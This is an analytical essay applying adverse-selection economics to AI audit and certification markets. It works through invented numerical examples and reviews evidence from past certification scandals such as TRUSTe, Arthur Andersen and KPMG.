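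Stahl and Strausz find this pattern in the car industry, where the supplier of a part, not the carmaker that buys it, requests the test in about 80% of cases. They assume testers are honest, and argue that a dishonest one would probably be found out, because part failures show up later and the tester faces liability and a damaged reputation. That argument is much weaker for AI safety. If nobody can tell whether a test was rigorous, an uncertified system may be a safe one whose developer saw no point in paying for certification, so customers can be less confident that a system without a certificate is unsafe.

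The result can also reverse if somebody subsidises the tests. When a test costs the customer less than it costs the certifier, customers can keep bad developers honest by checking only some of the time. Consumer organisations that sell test reports to the public, such as Stiftung Warentest in Germany, have operated with donations or government support. So customer-funded audits can work in this model, but switching to them would give up one real advantage of client payment. The case for changing who pays depends on how badly the client's money distorts the auditor's judgement.

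### Safe developers without a certificate

Certification can do harm even when it is honest. In *Welfare Effects of Certification under Latent Adverse Selection*, Creane, Jeitschko and Sim (2019) model a market where customers can't see quality but good sellers can still cover their costs, so adverse selection is latent, meaning it could happen but hasn't yet. They then add a certifier who never passes a bad seller and ask whether the market as a whole gains.

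The following example applies their formulas. Of 100 developers, 50 have good systems that cost 25 each to supply, and 50 have bad systems that cost nothing to supply and are worth nothing. There are 200 potential customers, each of whom wants one system, and their valuations of a good one are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Without certification, all 100 systems sell at a price of 25 to the customers who value good systems most. Those customers value a good system at 75 on average and have an even chance of getting one, so the total benefit is 3,750. Subtracting production costs of 1,250 leaves a gain of 2,500.

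A free and perfect certificate raises the gain to 3,125. Only the 50 good systems sell, half as many as before, and they go to the 50 customers who value them most.

Now suppose the certificate is free but the test passes only half of the good systems. All good developers apply, because certified systems sell for 87.5. Half of them fail and join the bad developers in the uncertified market. If they all stayed, a third of the 75 systems for sale there would be good, but only 25 customers would want one at a price of 25. The price therefore falls, the good developers who failed the test leave because they can't cover their costs, and customers stop buying uncertified systems. The total gain drops to about 1,719, which is 31% less than without certification. The test would have to pass at least 76% of good systems for the market as a whole to benefit.

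Even a perfect test makes the total gain lower than it was without certification if it costs more than 12.5 per developer. Good developers would still pay up to 50, because certification raises the price of their systems from 25 to 75. Each developer considers only its own profit, not how leaving the uncertified group affects the developers who remain in it. Strong sales of certificates therefore don't prove that certification increases the total gain.

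Creane and colleagues assume that a seller can't try again after failing, so their model doesn't include shopping. Certification can also do damage in their model only if the market already works. If good developers had already left, an honest certificate could only bring some of them back. AI partly fits this condition, since many customers buy uncertified systems today. The developers most at risk are small ones that have safe systems but can't afford an audit. If large customers began to insist on audits as expensive as those Brundage and colleagues describe, they might learn more about the systems they buy, but cautious start-ups might lose their market. However, the model counts bad sellers' profits as part of the total gain and leaves out harm to third parties. If uncertified systems were dangerous to others, driving them out would be a benefit.

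### Certificates that few customers understand

Economists developed most of this theory for other products. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) applies it directly to AI. The paper is a preprint, posted in March 2026, and has not been peer reviewed. It contains no data or worked numbers, and it models competition between certified and uncertified AI systems, not between auditors. Certificates in the model are always truthful, but only some customers can understand them.

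Two firms sell AI systems. Each first chooses between a low-quality model and a more reliable one, which is slower, costs more to run, and costs a fixed amount F to develop. A firm with the reliable model can then buy as much certification as it likes, after which both firms set prices. Customers differ in how well each firm suits them, for instance because they already know its interface. They lie along a line between the two firms, and t measures how much they dislike using the farther one.

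If firm 1 offers the reliable model and firm 2 doesn't, the share of customers who buy from firm 1 is

D₁ = 1/2 + (λ(x)v − ℓ − p₁ + p₂) / 2t

Here p₁ and p₂ are the prices, v is the value of the extra reliability and ℓ is the nuisance of a slower system. The share of customers who understand the certificate is λ(x), which rises with x, the amount of certification. All customers notice the delay, but only those who understand the certificate consider the reliability when buying. The others also benefit from it if they choose firm 1.

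Suppose v is 20, ℓ is 1 and t is 10, and the reliable model costs 3 more per customer to run. All amounts are averages per customer in the market. Suppose also that 30% of customers understand reliability without any certification, each unit of certification adds ten percentage points, and x units cost 0.2x². The firm with the reliable model maximizes its profit by buying two units for 0.8, which raises the share of customers who understand reliability to 50%. It then charges 15 while its rival charges 8, and it wins 60% of the market. It earns 6.4 after paying for certification but before subtracting F.

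If it had stayed with the low-quality model, both firms would have charged 10 and earned 5. So a firm will be the first to upgrade only if F is below 1.4. If its rival has already upgraded, a firm that stays behind earns 3.2, while one that follows earns 5 minus F, so it follows if F is below 1.8. The outcomes are therefore:

- If F is below 1.4, both firms offer the reliable model.
- If F is between 1.4 and 1.8, both may offer it or neither may, depending on what each expects of the other.
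- If F is above 1.8, both offer only the low-quality model.

Suppose the development cost F is 5. The first firm to upgrade would cut its profit from 5 to 1.4, so neither firm upgrades. But society would gain if one did. The reliable model is worth 16 more than the other after its delay and running cost, and 60% of customers would use it, for a total gain of 9.6. The net gain is 3.7 after subtracting 5 for development, 0.8 for certification, and 0.1 because some customers switch to a firm that suits them less well. Zhang and colleagues call this a quality trap, a range of development costs in which the market supplies only low quality although one reliable provider would make society better off. With these numbers, the range is from 1.8 to about 8.8.

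The trap is a separate obstacle from the one in the first example, because customers might still not reward reliability even if a government removed every lax auditor. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose standardised, legible certification that more customers can use. They also discuss minimum standards and liability, which don't depend on the customer's understanding.

Customers in this model who don't understand a certificate ignore it, and they draw no conclusion when a system has none. The trusting investors in the ratings model instead believe ratings too readily. Both kinds of customer are bad for a rigorous auditor, but a simpler certificate would affect them differently. It would help the first kind notice real quality. The second kind might trust it too much as well, unless it also showed how deep the audit went.

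Zhang and colleagues attribute the trap to limited understanding, but with these numbers that explains only part of it. If every customer recognised the reliable model's full value without a certificate, a firm would upgrade first at any cost F up to about 6.8, so one firm would now upgrade at a cost of 5. But society would gain from the upgrade at any F up to about 11.6, so between about 6.8 and 11.6 nobody makes an investment that would benefit society. This gap comes from ordinary competition, because the rival cuts its price and the reliable firm can raise its own by only about 8 for a system that customers consider worth 19 more. Customers keep much of the benefit, and the firm doesn't count that share when deciding whether to invest.

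## How a major incident can stop trade or shift it to better auditors

Suppose a bank's loan agent leaks thousands of applications a few months after an outside auditor passed it. Clients now have to reconsider how likely it is that the next audit they buy will be rigorous, even though no auditor has become worse. This section returns first to clients who want an audit for their own use. A rigorous audit is worth 100 to them and costs 70, a lax one is worth 20 and costs 10, and rigorous auditors stay only if clients believe that at least 62.5% of auditors are rigorous. These numbers are again invented. Most of the formal models below come from finance, and none uses data on AI audits.

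### What clients learn from one failure

Say that a system has a 2% chance of a serious failure in the year after a rigorous audit and a 10% chance after a lax one. Clients initially think any auditor is 75% likely to be rigorous. After a failure, the probability that the auditor involved is rigorous falls to

(0.75 × 0.02) / (0.75 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.10) = 0.375

Clients will then pay this auditor no more than 50. If it was rigorous but unlucky, it can't cover its costs and has to leave the market. If clients can't infer anything about other auditors' quality from this one's, the others carry on as before.

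But clients may not know who audited the failed system, in which case they suspect every auditor a little. With ten auditors, the average probability falls only to 0.7125, so clients will pay 77 and the market survives. With two auditors, it falls to 0.5625 and clients will pay only 65, so any rigorous auditor leaves, even one that had nothing to do with the failure. With three, the market is exactly at the threshold. A new standard with two or three audit firms is therefore in more danger from a failure whose auditor is unknown than an established standard with dozens.

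### Doubt about every auditor

One auditor's failure is probably evidence about the others, because audit firms may run the same public tests and hire people with the same training. Clients with little experience of AI audits may also be unsure whether most firms can do the work at all.

Suppose clients see two possibilities. Either 90% of auditors are rigorous, which they consider 75% likely, or only 30% are. The expected share is still 0.75. A randomly chosen audited system fails with a probability of 2.8% in the first case and 7.6% in the second, so a failure makes the second case more plausible. Its probability rises from 25% to 47.5%, and the expected share of rigorous auditors among all the firms that were not involved falls to

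0.525 × 0.9 + 0.475 × 0.3 = 0.615

Clients will now pay 69.2, which is 0.8 less than rigorous auditors need to stay in the market, so all of them leave. This happens regardless of how many auditors there are, and even if everyone knows which one passed the system that failed.

These figures account only for the failure, but systems that run without trouble are also evidence. About 20 years of trouble-free operation would offset one failure, so a client who learned that one system out of 50 had failed should have more confidence in auditors than before. But the news reports only the failures, so clients who follow it will probably lose too much confidence.

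### When audits become more valuable

An incident can also change what audits are worth. After seeing how much a leak costs, a client may decide that a lax audit does harm by giving clients the confidence to launch systems they should have held back. If a lax audit is now worth −20, an audit chosen at random is worth 120q − 20, where q is again the share of rigorous auditors. Rigorous auditors now need q to be at least 0.75 to stay in the market, which is what clients believed it was before the failure. Even the small loss of confidence in the case with ten auditors would therefore drive them out. Nobody would buy an audit from the lax auditors who remained, so trade would stop.

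The same leak also raises the value of finding faults. If a rigorous audit is now worth 140, an audit chosen at random is worth 160q − 20, and the threshold falls to 0.5625. Clients who doubt the whole profession and put the share of rigorous auditors at 0.615 will pay 78.4, so the rigorous auditors stay. If one auditor is clearly to blame and clients still believe that 75% of the others are rigorous, they will pay up to 100 for an audit from one of the others, compared with 80 before the incident.

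| What changed after the failure | Expected share of rigorous auditors | Share needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten auditors is suspect | 0.7125 | 0.625 | All stay |
| One of two auditors is suspect | 0.5625 | 0.625 | Only lax audits sell |
| Clients doubt the whole profession | 0.615 | 0.625 | Only lax audits sell |
| One of ten is suspect; lax audits now do harm | 0.7125 | 0.75 | Trade stops |
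| Clients doubt the whole profession; lax audits do harm; rigorous ones are worth 140 | 0.615 | 0.5625 | All stay |

An incident raises the value of rigorous audits only if clients think such an audit would have caught the fault. Suppose they conclude instead that even careful auditors miss such faults, and now value a rigorous audit at 85 and a lax one at 20. If three-quarters of auditors are rigorous, clients will pay at most 68.75 for a random audit. A rigorous audit costs 70, so the rigorous auditors leave, even though clients value their work at 15 more than it costs.

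### Crowding out, freeze or flight to quality

After an incident, rigorous auditors leave if clients will no longer pay enough for an audit of average quality to cover a rigorous auditor's cost. Lax auditors crowd them out if a lax audit is still worth more than the 10 it costs, and the market freezes if it is worth less.

The market for certificates can also freeze when developers choose the auditor and customers can't see which one they chose. In the earlier example, the lax auditor passed every system, 60% of them were safe, and customers paid 60. Suppose an incident shows customers that an unsafe system, which they had valued at zero, actually costs them 150. The average certified system is now worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 150, which is zero, so customers stop buying. Both sides could still gain from trade with rigorous audits, which would cost 3,000 for 100 systems and pass 60 safe systems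 and 8 unsafe ones, worth 4,800 in total to customers. But the incident alone doesn't bring the rigorous auditor back, because customers still can't recognise its certificates.

In a flight to quality, clients move from lax auditors to rigorous ones. This requires a way to tell them apart that costs less than the client gains from it. Suppose all auditors charge 75, and a specialist adviser can find a client a rigorous one for a fee of 30. Before an incident, hiring the adviser would raise the average value of an audit from 80 to 100. That gain of 20 is less than the fee, so clients don't hire advisers. An incident then changes the value of a lax audit to −20 and a rigorous one to 140. Hiring the adviser would now raise the average value from 100 to 140, a gain of 40, so clients hire advisers and lax auditors lose their business.

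The rigorous auditors must also have room for new clients. If 75 auditors can each do one audit a year and 100 clients want one, the fee rises or 25 clients wait. Once most lax auditors have left, clients gain little from paying an adviser to check auditors, so they stop, and lax auditors can return.

### Shocks and idle auditors

Models of how such markets react to shocks mostly cover assets, such as loans or whole companies. Two differences make it harder for an audit market to recover. First, the owner of a good asset can refuse a low price, keep collecting the income and sell next year, but an auditor can't store this month's unsold hours. Second, a bad asset leaves the market when somebody buys it to keep, whereas a lax auditor that sells an audit today can sell another tomorrow.

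Kurlat (2013), in *Lemons Markets and the Transmission of Aggregate Shocks*, models entrepreneurs who sell old projects to pay for new ones, when buyers can't tell which projects are good. He shows that the buyers' lack of information works like a tax on sales. Shocks to the economy change the tax rate, and the tax amplifies their effect on investment. The audit example has a similar hidden tax. A rigorous audit is worth 100 but sells for 20 + 80q, where q is the share of auditors that clients think are rigorous, so the rigorous auditor gives up 80(1 − q). That is 20 when q is 75% and 30.8 when q is 61.5%. The gain from a rigorous audit is only 30, so a tax of 30.8 ends the trade.

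A shock unrelated to audit quality can drive out rigorous auditors. If clients' budgets shrink and they value every audit 15% less, they will pay 68 for an average audit instead of 80. Rigorous auditors then leave, although their audits are still worth 85 to clients. An incident that makes companies postpone their AI projects could therefore do this even if nobody blames an auditor for it.

An earlier version, *Lemons, Market Shutdowns and Learning* (2010), finds that bad shocks can shut the market completely, and adds learning from past transactions. Such learning may be difficult in a market for audits. In the case where clients would pay only 69.2, news that two more systems had run for a year without failing would raise the fee to just above 70. But once the rigorous auditors have left, that news can come only from systems they audited earlier, because new audits reveal nothing about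 the rigorous auditors.

Clients might also use the fee to tell auditors apart. *Dynamic Adverse Selection* (Guerrieri and Shimer, 2014) models a market in which better assets sell at higher prices but are harder to sell, and their owners signal quality by accepting a lower chance of a sale. In this model, a change in the mix of sellers can cause a fire sale and a flight to quality. A lax auditor that passed for rigorous at a fee of 100 would earn 90 per client instead of 10. Clients can therefore trust that fee only if auditors who charge it fill at most one in nine of their client places, so that a lax auditor would gain nothing by charging it.

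An incident can make this signal more costly. If the value of a lax audit falls to 12, its seller earns only 2 per client and has less to lose by posing as rigorous. Auditors who charge 100 can then fill at most one place in 45. If the lax audit is worth no more than its cost, even a slim chance of a client at 100 would tempt its seller to charge that fee, so the fee can't separate the two types. Clients in such a market flee to quality and pay much more for rigorous work, but few of them get it. The signal also costs an auditor more than it costs the owner of an asset, who can keep what doesn't sell. An auditor with one client in nine places has to pay idle staff or find them other work.

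### One bad entrant

An incident that increases demand for audits might attract firms that can't do them. Chang and Darst (2023), in *Moldy Lemons and Market Shutdowns*, study how a few very bad participants affect markets in general. If people can hold contracts with several sellers at once, the market usually withstands them. But when participants have an alternative outside the market, the arrival of bad ones can set off a cascade of exits.

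A cascade among auditors could work as follows. Twenty auditors fall into four groups of five. Their audits are worth 100, 90, 80 and 70, and cost 84, 76, 69 and 61, including what the staff could earn by testing ordinary software. The average audit is worth 85, so every auditor can cover its costs at that price. Then a firm whose audits are worth nothing enters, and clients know it exists but not which firm it is.

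The average falls to 81, and the best five auditors leave. The average of the rest is 75, so the second group leaves. The average then falls to about 68 and then 58, and each time the best remaining group leaves because it can't cover its costs. Only the worthless newcomer is left, and nobody buys, even though the other 20 auditors were all worth hiring.

In this example the auditors can leave for other work, whereas Chang and Darst (2022), in an earlier version of the paper, describe buyers with outside options. They also found there that more precise information about participants makes cascades more likely. The market in the audit example is fragile partly because the best auditors were making little profit. If their cost had been 80 instead of 84, the newcomer would have driven nobody out.

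### Waiting for the investigation

After an incident, clients and auditors may expect an official investigation or further failures to show whom they can trust. The prospect of news can stop trade. *Waiting for News in the Dynamic Market for Lemons* (Daley and Green, 2009) shows this with an entrepreneur who wants to sell her company. She knows whether it is a hit or a letdown, but buyers don't. Buyers value a hit at 7.5 and a letdown at 2.5. If she never sells, a hit is worth 3 to her and a letdown is worth 1. She can sell today or in the next period, after buyers have seen whether the company earns 1 or nothing. A hit earns 1 with probability three-quarters, and a letdown with probability one-quarter. She is less patient than the buyers, so an immediate sale would always create a gain.

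Suppose buyers think a hit and a letdown are equally likely, so they would pay 5 today. The owner of a hit refuses because she can expect about 5.1 from waiting, since good earnings would probably raise the price. The owner of a letdown would accept 5, but buyers know that any price high enough to attract both owners will lose them money on average. They could offer 2.5, the value of a letdown, but that owner would also refuse, since waiting for a lucky result is worth 3.7 to her, so nobody sells. If today were the only chance to sell, both owners would accept 5.

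Trade stops like this whenever buyers put the probability of a hit between 12.5% and 54.8%. Above that range, both kinds of company sell immediately. Below it, some owners of letdowns give up and sell for 2.5, so buyers think those who hold out are more likely to have a hit. Bad news can therefore freeze a healthy market, and further bad news can start a partial sell-off. The published article, *Waiting for News in the Market for Lemons* (Daley and Green, 2012), finds that higher-quality news can make the outcome less efficient. The working paper explains that delay does the most damage when news is moderately informative, because nobody waits for worthless news and owners of letdowns have little to gain by holding out when news is very reliable.

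A developer with a certified AI system is in much the same position as the entrepreneur. It can turn down a low price and keep the system until investigators report, although its certificate may expire first. The model suggests a quick and thorough investigation would harm trade less than a slow one that leaves everyone half informed.

Waiting is more expensive for a rigorous auditor. Suppose it would lose 20 a year by keeping idle the staff needed for one yearly audit, and would earn a profit of 5 a year once clients returned. At 10% interest, that profit is worth 55 on the day the market recovers. The auditor should wait if it expects recovery within two years but close if it expects recovery in three, because its losses would then exceed the present value of the profit. A long freeze can therefore destroy skills that clients will want again.

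Asset markets can also recover without news. *Trading Dynamics in Decentralized Markets with Adverse Selection* (2011) describes how prices and the mix of assets change during such a recovery, and Daley and Green mention earlier work in which better and better goods sell at rising prices until all have sold. But this works when goods leave the market after they are sold. Lax auditors stay in the market after selling an audit, so waiting may never clear them out.

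### A bad name that newcomers inherit

Lost confidence can also change how auditors behave. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1993) models this problem with corruption in mind. In the model, some people never cheat, some always do, and the rest cheat when they benefit from it. An employer may not discover that someone has cheated before, so it judges a person with a clean record partly by how the whole group behaves.

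To apply his formulas to auditors, suppose 20% are always careful, 20% are always lax and 60% are opportunists. One auditor in ten leaves each year, and a new one drawn from the same mix replaces it. If an auditor has ever done lax work, clients have a 50% chance each year of finding out. Clients give important work only to auditors they consider at least 70% likely to be careful. Important work brings an auditor 100 a year more than minor work, and lax work saves an auditor 30 a year.

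Two outcomes are possible. If opportunists are careful, an auditor with a clean record is 88% likely to be careful. Such an auditor gets important work, and opportunists won't risk that income to save 30. If opportunists are lax, an auditor with a clean record is only 31% likely to be careful. Even careful auditors then get only minor work, so opportunists have no reason to be careful.

If lax work becomes extremely profitable for a single year, such as during a rush for certificates before a legal deadline, every opportunist cuts corners. They carry on afterwards because, in this version of the model, repeated lax work doesn't make a bad record worse. Even if every new opportunist were careful from then on, clients would need eight years before they could trust a clean record again. A newcomer won't stay careful that long, because eight years of lax work save it about 148, after allowing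 for interest and the chance of leaving, while the important work it might lose later is worth at most 98. So newcomers are lax too, the following year's newcomers face the same choice, and the bad outcome becomes permanent. In the published version, Tirole (1996) stresses that the stereotype comes from the group's history rather than from any trait its members share.

A short crackdown fails for the same reason. If inspectors made lax work unprofitable for one year, newcomers would still face seven years of suspicion and would cut corners as soon as the inspectors left. After a two-year crackdown, lax work would no longer clearly save more than it cost, so a recovery would be possible.

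Newcomers fare worse in the model than they would in the audit market, because the model's clients don't know how long anyone has been working, so a newcomer can't prove that it wasn't there in the bad year. An audit firm can usually show when it was founded, though clients may still suspect that a new firm employs the same people under another name. A single failed system is also a much smaller shock than a year in which every opportunist cheats. The model fits a case in which the incident reveals that cutting corners was already common.

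Tirole also considers firms whose customers see only the average quality of what the firm sells. Employees behave well because the firm might fire them. A firm with a good reputation can charge more and share more with its staff, so they fear dismissal more. Jobs at a firm with a bad reputation are worth less, which weakens the threat and tends to make the bad reputation last. The only remedy Tirole finds is to dismiss nearly all employees, including honest ones, if the firm can afford it. A standard under which several audit firms share one badge has a similar problem. If the badge loses its value, the audit firms no longer fear expulsion, just when the standard needs that threat to discipline them.

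### Restarting a frozen market

After the markets for mortgage-backed securities and bank lending froze in 2008, governments tried to restart them. In *Overcoming Adverse Selection*, Tirole (2011) explains how buying bad assets might help, but notes that adverse selection is only one of several explanations for the freeze.

In the simplest version of his model, each firm needs 30 for a new project that would bring it a net gain of 20, and it can raise the money only by selling an old asset. Only the firm knows what its asset is worth. Asset values are spread evenly from 12 to 100. A firm sells if the price plus the gain from the project is at least the asset's value. The price settles at 32, and all firms with assets worth up to 52 sell and invest. Then buyers learn that the worst assets are worth slightly less, 8 instead of 12. The price would have to fall to 28, which is less than the 30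 a project needs, so nobody sells.

The government can now offer to buy assets for 30. In equilibrium it gets those worth between 8 and 10, which belong to about 2% of firms. Without them, the remaining assets are good enough on average that private buyers also pay 30, and another 43% of firms sell to them and invest. The government loses about 21 on each asset it buys, but most of the trade it revives is between private parties. It can't pay less, because the assets' owners know that the market will recover and would rather sell there.

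Tirole concludes that restarting a market always costs money and is worth doing only if quality hasn't fallen too far. The prospect of a rescue also weakens the incentive to create good assets.

Philippon and Skreta (2012), in *Optimal Interventions in Markets with Adverse Selection*, reach similar conclusions about firms that borrow to invest. The government can't design a programme that attracts only good firms, and increasing investment always costs it money. In their model, the cheapest method is to lend or to guarantee private loans. They also point out that taking part carries a stigma, because lenders infer which firms needed help. *Bailout Stigma* (2020) examines this in a two-period model, where accepting a rescue can hurt a firm's reputation when it sells again. Tirole gives the example of the British bank rescue of 2008, which mostly weak banks joined, while stronger ones such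 as Barclays raised money in the market.

Philippon and Skreta list auditors among the institutions that normally limit adverse selection, and they expect governments to intervene after those institutions have failed. Government purchases of bad assets are a poor model for intervention when the audit market itself has failed, because buying lax audits would only give lax auditors more work. The government could instead pay auditors to close, but the rigorous ones would be the first to accept. At a fee of 70, a rigorous auditor only covers its costs and would take almost any sum to leave, while a lax auditor makes a profit of 60 per audit and would hold out for more.

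Adding to the fee would make more sense. When clients doubt the whole profession and will pay only 69.2, a subsidy of 0.8 per audit brings the rigorous auditors back. For 100 audits, the subsidy costs 80 and, if 61.5% of auditors really are rigorous, restores a gain of 1,845. If only half are rigorous and clients know it, the government must pay 10 per audit, or 1,000 in total, to restore a gain of 1,500. It should also expect lax firms to enter, because the subsidy goes to every auditor and, by restoring the higher fee, raises a lax auditor's profit from 10 to 60 per audit.

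## What happened in other certification markets after scandals

In the models, an incident can leave most of a market untouched, drive out careful auditors, stop trade or send clients to better auditors. To tell which of these followed scandals in older certification markets, it helps to ask what buyers learned, whether careful providers lost business, whether trade stopped, and whether something other than lost trust could explain the change. The evidence covers websites, company accounts, bonds and milk, but not AI audits.

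### A seal that marked the worse websites

A certificate can lose its value without a scandal. In the early 2000s, many websites displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe, a certifier that charged them up to $7,999 a year. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) examines whether sites with the seal were safer than sites without it. A certificate should raise a customer's confidence only if trustworthy sites get it more often than untrustworthy ones.

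To test this, Edelman had to know which sites were trustworthy, which neither customers nor TRUSTe could easily see. He used data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. (He discloses that he sat on its advisory board.) SiteAdvisor's software gave each sign-up form a fresh email address and counted the messages that arrived there. It also installed each program a site offered on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware. The company also checked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to bad sites. Edelman matched the results for about half a million popular sites with the member lists of TRUSTe and a smaller rival, BBBOnLine.

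| Sites | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |

About 0.38% of untrustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.17% of trustworthy ones. A customer who knew this would have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

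Site complexity might explain the gap, since complex sites may be more likely to want a seal and also have more features that can fail a test. Edelman therefore limited the comparison to sites with sign-up forms or downloads. The gap was smaller among these sites but still statistically significant. It also remained after adjustments for a site's popularity and for whether its address ended in .com or .org.

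TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings when an early version appeared. It objected that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy. It also said that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that all the others had to make changes first. The seal mostly concerned whether a site disclosed its privacy policy and kept to it. A site could do both and still send its users hundreds of emails a week. Edelman argues that users took the seal as a sign of good conduct in general. Both may be right, because a certificate can be accurate about what it covers and still mislead people who think it covers more.

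The two sides also disagree about enforcement. Edelman found no complaint that had led TRUSTe to require a change from a member, out of 3,416 it had received since January 2003. TRUSTe says complaints led it to expel Gratis Internet before New York's attorney general sued the company for selling users' data. But according to Edelman, TRUSTe had investigated the company in 2004 and cleared it.

Edelman also expected the seal to get worse over time, because TRUSTe's first members were reputable companies and later members can profit from that reputation if customers learn slowly. The figures fit this expectation. None of the 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006. However, he judged past members by how their sites behaved at the time of his study. A bad site that had joined in 1999 and since closed would not show up, so the true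 increase may have been smaller.

BBBOnLine charged about as much as TRUSTe but examined applicants in more detail. It also required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Its members look safer in the table, but three bad sites are too few to prove much. A group of that size with the ordinary failure rate would contain three or fewer bad sites about 7% of the time. Edelman writes that the result also holds among complex sites, but his table shows a negative, statistically insignificant estimate for BBBOnLine there.

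BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates when it closed the programme to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined. TRUSTe had more members in 2006 than in 2003. TRUSTe seems to have crowded out BBBOnLine without any scandal, although BBBOnLine also had a backlog of applications, so slow processing may have kept its membership low.

### What Enron did to Andersen's other clients

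Enron, a Houston energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after disclosing large losses and faults in its accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five largest accounting firms in the United States and had about 2,400 listed clients. On 10 January 2002, Andersen admitted that its staff had shredded documents about Enron. If investors had relied on Andersen's reputation, this admission gave them a reason to doubt the accounts of its other clients, and those clients' share prices should have fallen.

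Chaney and Philipich (2002), in *Shredded Reputation*, looked for such a fall with an event study, which compares a share's price movement around an announcement with the movement expected given the overall market. Their sample was the 284 Andersen clients in the S&P 1500, an index of American companies. Over three days, these clients lost about 2% of their value, and clients of the Houston office, which had audited Enron, lost about 4%. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt study ties public perception of auditor reputation to companies’ market value* (2002) gives the cost as $37.1 million, but this was the average loss per client, and the total was more than $10 billion.

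These losses are huge compared with audit fees. *Competition for Andersen's Clients* (Kohlbeck, Mayhew and colleagues, 2008) lists fees of about $392 million for 795 former Andersen clients, or roughly half a million dollars each. If lost trust in Andersen caused the whole fall, the average client in the index lost about 75 times that amount. Companies in the index were probably larger and paid higher fees than the average former client, so the real ratio would be lower. But even a much lower ratio would mean that investors valued audit quality far more than the fees suggest.

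Lost trust in Andersen may explain little of its clients' share-price losses, though. Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008), in *The market reaction to Arthur Andersen's role in the Enron scandal*, point out that the earlier study didn't control for other bad news in the same three days. Oil prices fell sharply, and Andersen's clients were in a different mix of industries from its rivals' clients. Suppose energy companies make up 60% of the Houston office's clients and 20% of everyone else's. If energy shares fall by 5% and other shares don't move, the Houston clients lose 3% and the others lose 1%, even if investors ignore who the auditor is. Nelson and colleagues conclude that oil prices and industry mix together explain the larger losses of Andersen's clients, including those in Houston. They also examined two other events in the scandal and found little sign of a reputation effect.

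This weakens the best-known evidence that investors punish an auditor's other clients, but it doesn't show that they trusted Andersen as much as before. Enron had collapsed five weeks before the admission, so share prices could already have reflected some of the loss of trust.

Later events are also hard to interpret. In *Auditor Reputation, Auditor Independence, and the Stock-Market Impact of Andersen's Indictment*, Krishnamurthy, Zhou and Zhou (2006) study clients' shares around 14 March 2002, when the Justice Department announced criminal charges against Andersen. By then a client's shares could fall just because it would soon need a new auditor. In *Audit Firm Reputation, Auditor Switches, And Client Stock Price Reactions*, Asthana, Balsam and Krishnan (2007) found that clients' shares rose when the clients announced they were leaving Andersen, and rose more if the shares had fallen more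 earlier. Investors may have welcomed a better auditor, or only been relieved that the company had found a replacement.

### Where Andersen's clients went

Clients were slow to leave. Fewer than 20 changed auditors in January and February 2002, according to Kohlbeck and colleagues. After the charges, 20 to 40 left each week, and the number reached 80 in the week after the trial began in May. By July only about 100 of Andersen's listed clients remained, and they had to leave because a jury had convicted the firm. (The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.)

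A client may stay for a while with an auditor it no longer trusts, so the delay doesn't prove that clients were unconcerned. Many were in the middle of their annual audits, when changing auditors is very difficult. Skinner and Srinivasan, in *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation*, add that a company that switches has to search for a new auditor and loses the old one's knowledge of its business.

Trade in audits didn't stop, because American law requires listed companies to have their accounts audited. GAO's *Public Accounting Firms* (2003), a report by the investigative office of the US Congress, traces 1,085 Andersen clients that had found new auditors by the end of 2002. The four remaining large firms, known as the Big Four, took 938 of them, and the other 147 went to 52 smaller firms. All but one of the clients with more than $5 billion in assets went to the Big Four, while 29% of those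 with less than $100 million chose a smaller firm.

In many cities a Big Four firm took over the local Andersen office, typically by hiring its partners and staff and paying Andersen about $100,000 per partner. Kohlbeck and colleagues count 39 such purchases among 65 offices, plus three specialist units. About 70% of the clients still with an office when it changed hands stayed with the buyer. They made up 177 of the 674 clients the researchers could classify. These clients probably kept much the same audit team under a new name, so their move to a Big Four firm was probably not a flight to quality, although public data don't show where individual auditors went. None of the Big Four bought the Houston office, which had earned more in audit fees from listed clients than any other Andersen office.

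Fees depended on how much choice a client had. In cities where nobody bought the Andersen office, clients generally got a discount from their new auditor because several firms competed for them. Clients with more than $1 billion in assets didn't, because only the Big Four could realistically audit them. Clients that turned down the firm that had bought their local office paid extra. The comparison covers 2001 and 2002, so a major accounting law that Congress passed in July 2002 may explain some of the changes.

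It is also unclear how bad Andersen's work was. *Did Houston clients of Arthur Andersen recognize publicly available bad news* finds that clients of Andersen's Houston office were slower to report bad news than Houston companies that used other large auditors. This suggests lax work in that office. But research on former Andersen auditors about 20 years later, reported by the American university BYU, points the other way. Only 0.8% of their clients had to correct their accounts, compared with 2.3% of their peers' clients. The former Andersen auditors also charged 4.4% more, which may mean that they worked more hours.

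If the same people did lax work at one firm and careful work at another, Andersen's problem was moral hazard, and replacing the auditors would have been the wrong remedy. Timothy Seidel, one of the researchers, believes that the former Andersen auditors are partly driven by a desire for redemption. Other firms may also have hired only the better Andersen auditors, in which case the later figures are weak evidence about the staff as a whole.

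### KPMG and ComROAD

An auditor's disgrace can lower its clients' share prices even if investors learn nothing about the quality of its audits. In the United States, shareholders who lose money can sue the auditor, so a solvent auditor is a kind of insurance. When Andersen looked likely to collapse, shareholders of all its clients stood to lose that insurance.

German law has long protected auditors from most such claims, which makes a German scandal a cleaner test. KPMG audited ComROAD, a listed technology company that had invented most of its sales. Weber, Willenborg and Zhang (2008), in *Does Auditor Reputation Matter?*, found that shares of KPMG's other German clients fell by 3% relative to the market around the main events of the scandal. Shares fell further at companies whose investors probably needed a good audit more. More clients than usual dropped KPMG that year, most of them small,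 recently listed companies similar to ComROAD.

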